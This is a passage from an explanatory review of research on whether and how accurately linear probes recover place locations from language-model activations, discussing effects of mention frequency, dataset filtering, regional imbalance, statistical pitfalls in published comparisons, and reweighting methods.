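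Causality correlated most strongly with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, such as "France" with "Paris" (0.82). The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Relations averaged a causality above 0.9 once their pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Some relations scored high with fewer co-mentions, so linear encoding can appear below these thresholds but becomes dependable above them. The averages passed 0.9 with fewer co-mentions in the larger models, though Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

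Relations with enough co-mentions already tended to have high causality at an early checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens and long before training ended. This makes it less likely that the correlation only reflects the progress of training. Still, Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linear encoding, because they could not afford to train comparison models on altered text.

These results also don't directly support a comparison of two towns, because each count is an average over a whole relation. The correlation shows that often-mentioned relations are encoded more linearly than rarely mentioned ones, but not that France is encoded more linearly than Bhutan within one relation. In the paper, a regression on measurements of the linear maps could estimate how often an individual object appeared in the training text to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but its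 estimates for subject-object pairs were little better than guessing the average.

Stars and their constellations are an exception. They appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the causality score was 44%, yet OLMo-7B gave the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples. A model can therefore recall rare facts without encoding them in a consistent linear form. If the same happens with locations, a linear probe will underestimate what the model has learned about obscure places. Gurnee and Tegmark found almost no benefit from nonlinear probes on their world places, but they had already removed places with little-read articles.

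### Why the company a name keeps may matter more than its count

Many mentions of a place contain almost no geographic information. A report that Aldermouth won 2–0 adds to the port's mention count without indicating where it is, while a sentence about the ferry from Aldermouth to Cherbourg narrows down its location considerably. Two towns with 1,000 mentions each could therefore give a model very different amounts of spatial information.

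Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, shows that a network can encode where places are after training only on relations between them. Park replaced the names of 5,075 real cities with random numbers, which removed any hints from spelling, and trained small networks on statements such as the distance between two cities. The networks never received coordinates. Some networks were trained on only one of seven kinds of statement. For six of those kinds, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the network's activations with an R² close to 1.

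A follow-up experiment suggests that it also matters which cities appear together. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained some networks on statements that never combined a city in the Americas with one elsewhere. These networks formed a separate map for each group, and the training data only weakly determined how the two maps fitted together. By analogy, a model might learn from local bus timetables which villages in a valley are close to each other without learning where the valley is.

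However, a model may be able to learn where a place is without seeing it mentioned alongside any particular other place. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the circular arrangement of the months survived. They explain this by a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that affects which other words appear with each month. Location could work the same way. Villa Tresmares might never appear with "Argentina" but still appear with Trelew and Rawson, two real towns in Chubut. Its co-mention count with "Argentina" would then be zero, although the text contains good evidence of its position.

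### From capital cities to coordinates

The mention thresholds for facts should not serve as cut-offs for coordinate probes. Text often names a country and its capital in one short phrase, so researchers can count how often the pair appears. Text rarely gives a town's latitude next to its name, and information about the town's location is spread over mentions of many neighbours and regional words. A town might be mentioned 20 times with each of 50 neighbours, which gives 1,000 useful co-mentions even though no single pair is common.

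A model can also locate a town with varying precision, placing it on the right continent, in the right province or near the right river, whereas it either names the right capital or doesn't. A few mentions may be enough for a rough position, which later mentions refine, so the error might fall gradually as mentions accumulate, without a threshold.

The methods also differ. A linear relational embedding comes from the model's processing of a prompt, and the causality score tests whether changing the activation changes the answer. A coordinate probe is trained on a list of true positions and can use patterns shared by thousands of places. It might locate a rarely mentioned town from a weak association with Chubut, because it has already learned from better-known places which direction in the activations corresponds to the region. Coordinates could therefore become decodable with fewer mentions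 than a capital needs, though a precise position might require more.

### The missing experiment on mention counts

To show that mentions cause better encoding, an experiment would have to change how often places appear in training and then measure the effect on a coordinate probe. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with real or invented places, so the causal link is untested. No study from those years appears to have followed a coordinate probe across checkpoints separately for frequent and rare places either, although this would be easier because OLMo and Pythia checkpoints are public.

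Park's experiments come closest, but they vary the kind of statement instead of the number. After training a network on all seven kinds, Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Each kind of statement used in fine-tuning contributed 100,000 examples with at least one invented city. A probe fitted to the real cities misplaced the invented ones by nearly ten times as much when the fine-tuning data included statements about distance. A network trained with the invented cities from the start encoded them as well as any others. The content of a mention and its timing in training can therefore matter even when the number of examples is similar.

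Merullo and colleagues found that their thresholds held no matter when in training a relation reached them, but they did not test facts that first appeared late, for which timing might matter. In Park's networks, the arrangement of the cities was largely fixed after about 15% of training. Yang and Park also found that the separate maps of the Americas and the rest of the world did not merge when the missing statements linking the two regions were added after the main training. Both results come from tiny networks trained on artificial statements, so they may not apply to a language model that first encounters a town late in training.

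Networks trained on the same data can also differ by chance. Yang and Park trained 278 such networks, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The final training losses were within 5% of each other, but after fine-tuning on a new task about angles, accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. If researchers trained one network with few mentions of a town and another with many, they could mistake this kind of variation for an effect of frequency.

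A better test would vary how often cities are mentioned within each network's training data. Researchers could adapt Park's setup by randomly assigning each city to appear in 10, 100 or 1,000 statements, drawing the other cities in those statements the same way for all three groups, and repeating the training with several random starts. Random assignment would make frequency unrelated to location or region. To separate the effect of raw mention from that of co-mention, they could add statements that name a city but contain no spatial information, such as a randomly assigned colour, and see whether those also improve the probe's accuracy.

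## Do probes locate familiar places more accurately?

Without an experiment that varies how often places are mentioned, the evidence is correlational. If familiarity helps, the probe should make smaller errors on places with more mentions or more residents. Godey and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found no correlation between a place's population and the size of the error. They found a mild negative correlation between the error and how often the training text names the place's country, so errors tended to be smaller in frequently named countries. For the smallest model, this correlation was not statistically significant.

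The comparison could have missed a substantial effect of familiarity, so it does not establish that familiarity matters little. Errors also depend on where a place is, for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned about that place.

### The 2024 comparison

Godey and colleagues studied how geographic information changes with model size. They took 39,504 place names from Gurnee and Tegmark's world set and put each one into the question "Where is X in the world?". They fitted the same kind of probe to the activation at the name's last token and tested it on about 7,900 held-out places. The scores come from each model's best layer, usually the last.

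The study covered six families of left-to-right language models (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo, Llama-2 and the multilingual mGPT), as well as BERT and several related models, which process the words on both sides of a name. Larger models generally scored higher. For Pythia, R² rose from 0.34 with 14 million parameters to 0.55 with 160 million, 0.68 with 1 billion and 0.75 with 2.8 billion.

Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more numbers to fit. To check whether this explained the improvement, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. But in ridge regression, duplicating every number has the same effect as halving the penalty, so this check can't show whether additional distinct numbers would help. Barenholtz controls for length better by compressing every representation to 300 numbers before fitting the probe.

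The multilingual models did worse than expected, given that multilingual text presumably mentions a wider range of places. XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, scored below comparable models, and mGPT scored slightly below Pythia models of the same size. Multilingual models have to divide their capacity among many languages, and a probe on English questions may miss what they learned from text in other languages.

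Godey and colleagues used several sizes of Pythia for the error analysis. They calculated the squared error of the predicted coordinates for each test place and correlated it with four traits.

| Trait | Measured for | Correlation with squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | Each place | Negative (larger errors in the south), slowly weakening as models grow |
| Longitude | Each place | Mild |
| Population | Each place that has an estimate | None found |
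| Mentions of the country's name | Each country | Mild and negative, not significant for the smallest model |

They also mapped Pythia-1B's errors, which were large in Oceania, South Asia and South America and smallest around the latitudes of Europe and North America. They concluded that a minority of people benefit from the models' better geographical knowledge, because accuracy follows the training text more than it follows population.

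### Why errors are larger in the south

A probe would probably make larger errors in the south even if the model had learned as much about the south as about other regions. When the activations give imperfect information about latitude, the regression keeps its predictions close to the average latitude of the training places. Most of those places are in the northern hemisphere, so southern places are further from the average and the probe misplaces them by more.

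For a well-calibrated regression, the average size of this pull follows from R². A place with true latitude $y$, in a sample with mean $\bar{y}$, has an expected error of about

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y-\hat{y}\mid y\,] \approx (1-R^2)(y-\bar{y})$$

Suppose the training places average 30° north. Aldermouth, at 51° north, is 21° from the average, and Villa Tresmares, at 43° south, is 73° from it. If R² for latitude is 0.75, as it is for Pythia-2.8B overall, the pull toward the average is about 5° for Aldermouth and 18° for Villa Tresmares. For the smallest Pythia, whose R² is 0.34, the pull is about 14° and 48°, respectively. The pull weakens as R² rises, so it could also explain why the correlation with latitude weakened in larger models.

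The pull towards the average position complicates the result for country names. Godey and colleagues found that northern countries tend to have more mentions (p = 0.06), so the number of mentions may correlate with error partly because of this pull. The pull may also explain the weaker result for the smallest model, since any effect of familiarity is hard to detect if most of a probe's error reflects distance from the average. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing countries that are about equally far from the average position but differ in how often they appear in text.

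Measuring errors in degrees creates two further distortions. A degree of longitude is 111 km at the equator but only 56 km at 60° north, so squared degrees exaggerate errors in northern Europe and may hide some of its advantage. The jump in longitude at the date line instead makes the gap between regions look larger. If a Pacific island is at 179° west and the probe puts it at 179° east, the prediction is 2° away but counts as an error of 358°, which could account for some of the large errors in Oceania. Distances measured along the Earth's surface avoid both problems.

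### Why the population result is weak evidence

Godey and colleagues do not report how many places the correlation covers or how they treated entries without a population, such as lakes and cathedrals. If they entered zeros, famous landmarks would be at the bottom of the population scale with the smallest villages.

They also appear to have used raw population, since they mention logarithms only for the error map. This could hide most of the relationship between population and error. Suppose a sample has 600 places with 1,000 inhabitants, 300 with 10,000, 90 with 100,000, nine with a million and one with 10 million. The error is 1,000 km in the smallest places and falls by exactly 200 km with each tenfold increase in population. The correlation between error and the logarithm of population is then −1, but the correlation with raw population is only −0.31, because the ten largest cities account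 for nearly all the variance in population.

Real errors also depend on many things other than population, so their correlation with log population would be much weaker than −1. If it were −0.1 in a sample like this one, the correlation with raw population would be about −0.03. With 4,000 places, that is close to the usual threshold for significance, so a study would miss it about half the time.

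Squared errors have a long tail too. A town that the probe misplaces by 100° adds as much squared error as 10,000 towns misplaced by 1°. A few extreme misses, perhaps caused by famous namesakes, can therefore dominate the correlation. Taking the logarithm of both variables or correlating their ranks would reduce this problem.

Gurnee and Tegmark's page-view filter also removed the places for which familiarity should matter most. A village that remains in the data is likely to be known for something other than its size, so population is a worse proxy for familiarity in this dataset than among places in general.

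The comparison between population and country names is also unfair, because Godey and colleagues measured population for each place but mentions for each country. Every place in a country has the same mention count, so the count can only correlate with differences in error between countries. If those differences make up 20% of the variance in error, no country-level trait can have a correlation with error stronger than $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45. A mild correlation across places could therefore reflect a fairly strong one across countries. Comparing both traits at the same level would be more informative, for example by correlating each country's average error with its population and with its mention count.

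Country size may also hide an effect of mentions. Barenholtz found that probes are much better at finding a place's country than at ordering places within it. If a probe puts every place near the centre of the right country, its errors will be larger in Russia than in Belgium. Large countries tend to appear often in text, so this would work against the negative correlation between mentions and error that familiarity should produce.

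### Neighbouring places share errors

An ordinary p-value is calculated as if each place provided independent evidence. But if a probe puts one town in Chubut too far north, it will probably do the same with the neighbouring towns, because their names have similar associations. A hundred such towns therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred towns scattered around the world.

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, provide evidence that neighbouring places have similar activations. They ran about 20,000 place names from Britain and Northern Ireland, Italy and four American states through Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. For each number in the activations at three layers, they calculated Moran's I, a standard measure of whether nearby places have similar values:

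$$I=\frac{n}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value for place $i$, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is positive for neighbours and zero for other pairs. The result is close to 0 if neighbours are no more alike than distant places, and positive if they are more alike. About 15% of the 12,288 numbers had a statistically significant result of at least 0.3.

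Some of this similarity comes from the input, because De Sabbata and colleagues followed each name with its province, state or country. The input can't explain all of it, since some values changed gradually from northern to southern Italy even though the input named only the province. De Sabbata and colleagues measured activations, not probe errors, but a linear probe gives similar predictions for similar activations, so shared errors are likely. Researchers could check by calculating Moran's I for the errors.

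The effect on a p-value can be large. For a trait that is the same for every place in a country, the effective number of independent places is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of places, $m$ the number per country and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of two places in the same country. Suppose 8,000 test places are spread evenly over 200 countries and $\rho$ is 0.3. The effective number is then only 630. A correlation of −0.05 has a p-value of about 0.00001 if all 8,000 places are independent, but about 0.2 with the smaller number.

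Godey and colleagues do not mention a correction for this, so their p-values for the effect of country mentions may be too small. Population varies within countries, so the p-value for population should be less affected. A simple remedy is to repeatedly draw whole countries at random, with replacement, recalculate the correlation for each draw, and use the spread of the results as the margin of error. Where neighbouring countries also have similar errors, researchers could draw larger regions instead.

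### Are larger models more unequal?

Godey and colleagues also report that larger models are more geographically biased. They averaged the squared error for each country or continent and summarised the differences with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient rose with model size. In its standard form, for $N$ regions with average errors $x_i$, it is

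$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2N\sum_i x_i}$$

A coefficient of 0 means that all regions have the same error, and values near 1 mean that one region has almost all of it. The formula Godey and colleagues print leaves out the 2 in the denominator, so it gives twice the standard value and can approach 2, although they describe 1 as the maximum. This may only be a misprint, and doubling every value would not change whether the coefficient rises with model size.

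The Gini coefficient can rise even when errors fall in every region and the absolute gap between regions shrinks. Suppose a small model has errors of 300 in one region and 100 in another, and a larger model has errors of 120 and 30. The gap shrinks from 200 to 90, but the coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.30 because it measures relative inequality, and the error fell by 70% in the better region and by only 60% in the worse one.

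The Gini coefficient can rise or fall for the same change in accuracy, depending on whether it is calculated from success rates or failure rates. Suppose a small model locates 40% of places in one region and 80% in another to within 500 km, and a larger model locates 70% and 95%. The Gini coefficient of the success rates falls from 0.17 to 0.08. The failure rates drop from 60% and 20% to 30% and 5%, but their Gini coefficient rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

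Godey and colleagues have separate evidence that regional differences persist. As models grew, the error fell on every continent, but the gap between continents did not shrink significantly. If the gap stays the same while the average error falls, the Gini coefficient has to rise. Their evidence supports the claim that larger models have not closed the gap, but not the stronger claim that they have widened it.

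Chance may also contribute. Some countries probably have only a few test places, so one very large error can determine a country's average. As models improve, most errors become small but a few remain very large, so the averages of these countries may differ more in relative terms even without regional bias. Researchers could estimate how much of the coefficient comes from chance by randomly reassigning the test places to countries, keeping the number per country the same, and recalculating the coefficient.

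Even a real increase in inequality would not show that familiarity caused it, because the Gini coefficient does not depend on which countries have the large errors. A direct test would compare the errors of frequently and rarely mentioned countries at each model size.

### Reporting errors by frequency

Stratifying the results, or reporting them separately for groups of similar places, would answer the question better than a single correlation. For Pythia, a researcher could count how often each place's name appears in the Pile and sort the places into tenfold bins, such as 10 to 99 mentions and 100 to 999. The researcher would then report each bin's median error in kilometres, with an interval calculated by drawing whole countries at random as described above. Places whose names have unreliable counts, such as Fully or Paris, Texas, should go into a separate group.

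Bins can show a nonlinear relationship between mentions and error. The error might fall steeply up to 1,000 mentions and then stay level, or it might only begin to fall after a few hundred. A correlation would be similarly negative for both patterns. The intervals also matter, because the rarest and most common bins may contain few places, or places from only a few countries.

The Pile's public index makes this practical for Pythia, although the world set's missing obscure places would still limit the lowest bins.

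R² is a bad choice for comparing bins because each bin has its own spread of coordinates. Suppose a probe's average squared error for latitude is 40 in both the familiar and the obscure bin, a typical miss of about 700 km. If the variance in latitude is 400 among the familiar places and 100 among the obscure ones, then

$$R^2_{\text{familiar}}=1-\frac{40}{400}=0.90,\qquad R^2_{\text{obscure}}=1-\frac{40}{100}=0.60$$

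A reader would conclude that the probe locates familiar places much better, although it does equally well on both.

Garg shows in a controlled setting that changing the data can lower a probe's R² without making the representation worse. He trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies, a task where he could calculate the best score any method could reach from the same input. When he changed the mix of studies, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. After he subtracted what simple inputs could predict, the probe still recovered about four-fifths of the available information.

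No comparable limit is known for place names, so researchers comparing bins should report distances. If they also want a unitless score, they can divide each bin's squared error by the variance of the whole sample, so that bins with equal errors get equal scores.

### Training on familiar places and testing on obscure ones

A large error in the obscure bin could mean that the activations contain little information about those places, or that the probe, fitted mostly to familiar places, decodes that information incorrectly. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train one probe on familiar places and another on obscure ones, then test both on held-out places from each group.

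| Trained on familiar places, tested on obscure ones | Trained and tested on obscure places | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small error | Small error | The model encodes both groups in much the same way |
| Large error | Small error | The activations contain the location of obscure places, but in a different form |
| Small error | Large error | The encoding is shared, but activations for obscure places are too noisy to fit a probe |
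| Large error | Large error | A linear probe can recover little about obscure places |

The second pattern could arise simply because obscure places have weaker associations. Suppose, in the simplified model where an activation is a sum of associations, that Villa Tresmares's associations have the right directions but half the strength of a familiar town's. A probe trained on familiar places, with an intercept of 30° north, would move its prediction south by only half the required 73° and put the town at 6.5° south. Researchers can detect this by plotting true against predicted latitudes for the obscure places. A slope of 2 would mean the predictions move in the right direction but only half as far as they should.

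The reverse test should then produce the opposite error. A probe trained on obscure places would learn weights twice as large, and would place Aldermouth at 72° north, which is 42° north of the intercept instead of 21°. In practice, the ridge penalty and the noise in obscure activations would both shrink the weights and reduce the overshoot.

The two groups need to cover the same parts of the world. If most familiar places are in Europe and most obscure ones in South America, a probe trained on the familiar group could fail on the obscure group because its training data included few places in South America. Taking the same number of familiar and obscure places from each country would prevent this and give both probes training sets of the same size.

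### Recent studies

No probing study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report probe errors separately by place frequency or population, or to train probes on familiar places and test them on obscure ones. Barenholtz comes closest, since he separates differences between countries from differences within them and tests probes on continents left out of training. Both splits are by location, so they don't show whether a probe does worse on a country's obscure places than on its famous ones.

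*Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (Decoupes and Guille, April 2026) trained probes on 100 of the 1,000 most populous municipalities in metropolitan France and tested them on the other 900. It compared Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, and reported errors in kilometres by model, language and type of question, but not by population. Adding this breakdown should be easy, because the code is published and the municipalities come from a database that lists populations. It would still cover only the larger towns, since France has 8,853 municipalities with more than 1,000 inhabitants.

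Decoupes and Guille's probe did systematically better when the input was a question such as "Where is the city of La Rochelle?" than when it was the name alone, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found that questions made almost no difference. The words "the city of" could help the model distinguish the city of Nancy from the personal name. If so, the improvement should be largest for names with a common second meaning, but Decoupes and Guille did not test this.

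Asking a model for a location is a different test from probing it, because a model can encode a location without being able to state it. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) gave 14 models a pair of coordinates and asked for the city. It grouped the cities by population (at least 500,000, 100,000 to 500,000, and fewer than 100,000) but did not report accuracy for each group. Models often named a larger city nearby, such as the Nigerian state capital Akure instead of the town of Emure-Ekiti. Average accuracy was 14.7% in North America and 2.6% in South Asia. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser, 2023) asked for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA had an average error of 1,082 km with a prompt that produced usable answers for 84% of the cities, and 521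 km with one that did so for only 10%. The second error may be smaller because the model answered mainly for cities it knew well.

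## How the choice of places changes the score, and how reweighting corrects it

A probe's average error depends on which places are in the average. Researchers choose these places when they build a dataset, and they often leave out ones they don't expect a language model to know. The same model and probe can therefore score better or worse on a different list. Reweighting, which counts some places more than others, can correct the average to represent a chosen set of places, but only if the list includes some places of every relevant kind in that set.

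### Which places the 2023 data leave out

Gurnee and Tegmark's minimum of 5,000 English Wikipedia page views from 2018 through 2020 would have excluded Villa Tresmares from their world set.

The paper's United States set leaves out cities with fewer than 500 people, most duplicate city and county names, and everything outside the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. For zip codes, the main minimum was 10,000 people, but the paper also mentions a density above 50 and a population above 2,000. The wording is ambiguous, but it probably means that smaller zip codes were kept if they met both of these conditions.

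The paper describes no popularity filter for New York City, although Gurnee and Tegmark did remove many entries for buoys. The low New York score therefore comes from a list that still includes obscure entries, while the high world score comes from a list without them.

Besides the skew towards English-speaking countries, Gurnee and Tegmark note that the world set has many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. They warn that this uneven mix of place types could create unwanted correlations that affect the probes.

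The set is also uneven across continents. Barenholtz counted 32,603 of its places by continent, leaving out those whose names contain no word in the vocabulary of GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. The table compares his counts with approximate shares of the world's population and land, excluding Antarctica and counting all of Russia as European.

| Continent | Places | Share of places | Share of population | Share of land |
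|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,406 | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Americas | 9,953 | 31% | 13% | 31% |
| Asia | 7,104 | 22% | 59% | 23% |
| Europe | 9,614 | 29% | 9% | 17% |
| Oceania | 3,526 | 11% | 0.6% | 6% |

The world set has more places in Oceania than in Africa, although Africa has more than 30 times as many people. The studies by Godey and colleagues and by Barenholtz inherit this imbalance, and so does *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), whose dataset builds on the world set. Garg started from several of the published scores, so his comparisons also depend on the original choice of places.

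Bhandari and colleagues instead selected places by population, with a cut-off of 100,000 inhabitants. Aldermouth would pass both this filter and the page-view filter, and Villa Tresmares would pass neither. Gettysburg would pass only the page-view filter, while an Asian city of 150,000 people with few English-speaking readers might pass only the population filter. Scores from the two kinds of dataset are therefore not directly comparable, because a population cut-off keeps some large but obscure cities and removes all small but famous ones.

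In prompting studies, missing answers can further limit which places count toward the score. Like the smaller version, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had a lower average error with a prompt that produced fewer usable answers (386 km for 31% of the cities, against 864 km for 89%). Bhandari and colleagues suspect that a model tends not to produce coordinates for cities whose coordinates were missing from its training text. Comparing prompts only on cities for which both produced usable answers would make the errors easier to interpret.

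### How leaving out obscure places lowers the average error

Suppose a full list has 2,000 familiar places with a mean error of 300 km and 8,000 obscure places with a mean error of 1,500 km. The average error is

$$\frac{2{,}000\times 300+8{,}000\times 1{,}500}{10{,}000}=1{,}260\text{ km}$$

If a filter keeps all the familiar places but only 2,000 of the obscure ones, the average becomes

$$\frac{2{,}000\times 300+2{,}000\times 1{,}500}{4{,}000}=900\text{ km}$$

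The error falls by 29%, even though the model, the probe and every individual prediction are the same.

Barenholtz's results include a real example of such a difference between groups. His Wikipedia vectors cover 89% of the world places, and he scored the places with and without a vector separately, using a probe trained on both. For Llama-2-7B, R² was 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude on the 5,995 test places with a vector, but 0.70 and 0.71 on the 695 without one. He cautions that scores on the covered places overstate accuracy on the full dataset.

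R² on the full test set is 0.88 for both latitude and longitude. Leaving out the uncovered places barely changes it, because they make up only about a tenth of the set. If they made up half, and the covered and uncovered places had the same average position and spread, R² for latitude would be about 0.80.

Familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Barenholtz matched places to vectors by name, and the vectors date from April 2018, so a well-known place could lack a vector because its article had a different title then. The scores for averaged GloVe vectors, which depend only on the words in the name, also fell, from 0.48 and 0.55 to 0.34 and 0.28. The uncovered places may therefore have less informative names or a different spread of coordinates.

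In the invented example, reweighting can recover the original average. Each remaining obscure place stands for four in the full list, so giving it a weight of 4 brings the average back to 1,260 km. But this works only if the 2,000 remaining places are typical of the obscure group. If the filter kept the better-known ones, with a mean error of 1,000 km, the weighted average would be 860 km, which is far too low. Reweighting also fails if the filter removes every obscure place, because none remain to be weighted.

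The page-view filter removes the least-read places entirely, so none are left to reweight. Giving more weight to places just above 5,000 views would help only if their errors were similar to those of places below the threshold. To find out, researchers would have to add some of the excluded places back from DBpedia.

The filter is also stricter in some countries than in others. An unremarkable English village can reach 5,000 views from local readers, while a Brazilian town whose residents read Wikipedia in Portuguese may need some international fame. The filter would then remove a larger share of Brazil's lesser-known places than of England's. This could make the probe's errors look more equal across countries than they would on a complete list.

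### Why filtering by page views can hide the effect of population

Population and notability both increase page views, so the small places that pass the filter tend to be unusually notable. Statisticians call the resulting distortion collider bias.

In the following invented sample, the probe locates cities much better than villages overall.

| Type of place | Number | Mean error | Passes the filter |
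|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary village | 900 | 1,500 km | No |
| Notable village | 100 | 500 km | Yes |
| Ordinary city | 80 | 600 km | Yes |
| Notable city | 20 | 300 km | Yes |

Before filtering, the mean error is 1,400 km for villages and 540 km for cities. The filter removes the ordinary villages, which lowers the mean for villages to 500 km and leaves the mean for cities at 540 km, so cities now have a slightly larger error than villages.

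This may help explain why Godey and colleagues found no correlation between population and error. The real filter is probably less severe than the invented one, since many ordinary villages will have reached 5,000 views. Repeating the correlation with places below the threshold would show how much the filter affects the result.

### How regional density affects the probe and its score

A coordinate probe uses one set of weights for the whole world. If an association has different geographical meanings in two regions, the region with more training places has more influence on its weight.

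Suppose that places strongly associated with sheep farming are 10° further north than the rest of their activation would suggest if they are in Europe, and 20° further south if they are in Oceania. The training set has 900 such places in Europe and 100 in Oceania, all with equally strong associations. With no penalty, least squares sets the adjustment for sheep farming to the average:

$$\frac{900\times 10+100\times(-20)}{1{,}000}=7^\circ$$

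The probe moves all of these places 7° north, which leaves an error of 3° in Europe and 27° in Oceania. If the two regions had equal total weight, the probe would move the places 5° south, and the error would be 15° in both regions. A real probe uses thousands of other numbers, some of which distinguish Europe from Oceania, so the conflict between the two regions should be milder.

The surplus of British railway stations could have a similar effect. Gurnee and Tegmark found that places of different types separate along the directions in which the activations vary most, so a probe can easily detect a place's type. If most stations in the training data are British, the regression can lower its error by shifting its predictions for all stations, including those in India, towards Britain.

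Gurnee and Tegmark tested how much the probe depends on type by leaving one type of place out of training at a time. For Llama-2-7B, the average proximity error on the omitted type rose from 0.120 to 0.151, where chance is 0.5, so the probe still works on a type it was not trained on. But this is an average over broad types, and the effect could be larger for stations.

Density also affects the proximity error directly. Suppose the probe misplaces a village near Leeds by 500 km, and 600 of the 7,900 test predictions lie closer to the village than its own prediction does. Its proximity error is then 0.076. If 300 of those predictions are for railway stations, removing them from the test set lowers the error to 300/7,600, or 0.039. In a thinly covered part of Siberia, only eight predictions might lie closer after a 500 km miss, which gives a proximity error of 0.001.

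The number of places the dataset lists in an area may depend more on how thoroughly English Wikipedia covers that area than on how many settlements are there.

### Choosing a target population

Reweighting requires a target population, the set of places or people that the average should represent. Suppose Aldermouth has 300,000 people, represents 50 km² of land and has 5,000 mentions in the training text, while Villa Tresmares has 900 people, represents 5,000 km² and has five mentions. The probe's error is 200 km for Aldermouth and 3,000 km for Villa Tresmares. The average error for the two towns is about 203 km when weighted by mentions, 208 km when weighted by population and 2,970 km when weighted by land area.

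| Target | Weight of each place | Question | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every listed place | 1 | How large is the error for a random entry in the list? | 1,600 km |
| Every inhabitant | Population | How large is the error for a random person's home town? | 208 km |
| Equal land area | Land the place represents | How large is the error for the place nearest a random point on land? | 2,972 km |
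| Every mention | Number of mentions | How large is the error for a random mention in the training text? | 203 km |

Each average measures something different. Most published scores weight every listed place equally, which is reasonable if the list is meaningful in itself, such as all the municipalities in a country. Equal weighting is harder to justify for the world set, because the places in it depend on what DBpedia covers and what English speakers read about.

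In *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied which cities language models treat as typical. They asked ten open models to rate anonymous city profiles and analysed the ratings with three sets of weights. One counted every city equally, one counted every resident equally, and one gave each world region the same total weight. They treated the three results as answers to different questions. Their study involved no coordinates or activations, but a probing study could likewise report its errors separately for each set of weights.

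Godey and colleagues conclude that a minority of people benefit from the models' better geographical knowledge. Their error correlations give a village the same weight as a metropolis, so they can be misleading about how many people benefit. An average error weighted by population would be more relevant.

Each target has practical difficulties. An average over inhabitants has to leave out lakes and cathedrals. Population weights could also count the same person three times in the United States set, which includes overlapping counties, cities and zip codes, unless the researcher uses only one type. For land area, a researcher can assign every point on land to the nearest listed place, but an isolated research station could then represent a huge territory. Weighting by mentions requires a count for each place, which is hard to get when names are ambiguous.

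A simpler method is to weight groups of places instead of individual ones. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the sample and $q_g$ of the target population, each of its places gets the weight

$$w_g=\frac{q_g}{p_g}$$

When the weights are based on each continent's share of population, a place in Asia gets a weight of about 2.7 and one in Oceania about 0.05. This corrects the balance between continents but not within them. If the Asian places in the data are unusually well known, the weighting does not correct for that.

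### Weighting the training set and the test average

Researchers can apply weights when they fit the probe, when they average its errors, or both. Weighted ridge regression multiplies each training place's squared error by its weight $w_i$:

$$\hat{W}=\arg\min_W\sum_i w_i\|y_i-W^\top a_i\|_2^2+\lambda\|W\|_2^2=(A^\top DA+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top DY$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation for place $i$, $y_i$ is its true coordinates, and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights $w_i$. Multiplying each row of $A$ and $Y$ by $\sqrt{w_i}$ and fitting an ordinary ridge regression gives the same result. If the probe has an unpenalised intercept, researchers should first subtract the weighted means from the activations and coordinates.

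Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the penalty $\lambda$. Researchers should therefore scale the weights to average 1 and choose $\lambda$ again by cross-validation with the same weights. Otherwise, a change in the score could come from a different effective penalty instead of the new balance of places.

Weighting the test average leaves the probe alone. With test weights $v_i$, the weighted R² for one coordinate is

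$$R^2_v=1-\frac{\sum_i v_i(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i v_i(y_i-\bar{y}_v)^2}$$

where $\bar{y}_v$ is the weighted mean of the true coordinates. The weights affect the denominator as well as the errors, so R² can rise even if the weighted error in kilometres also rises. Reporting both avoids confusion. In the proximity error, researchers can also weight the predictions being compared, so that 300 extra railway stations don't count as 300 separate places.

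Weighting the test places shows how well an existing probe works for the target population, while weighting the training places shows how well a linear probe could work if it were fitted for that population. Researchers could separate the two effects by fitting one probe with training weights and one without, then scoring both with the same test weights.

If a single linear probe can decode all regions equally well, weighting the training places should make little difference beyond sampling noise. If the weighted probe does much better in Oceania and worse in Europe than the unweighted one, as in the sheep-farming example, a single linear map probably can't fit both regions well. In that case, a low score for Oceania from the unweighted probe doesn't mean that the activations contain little information about places there.

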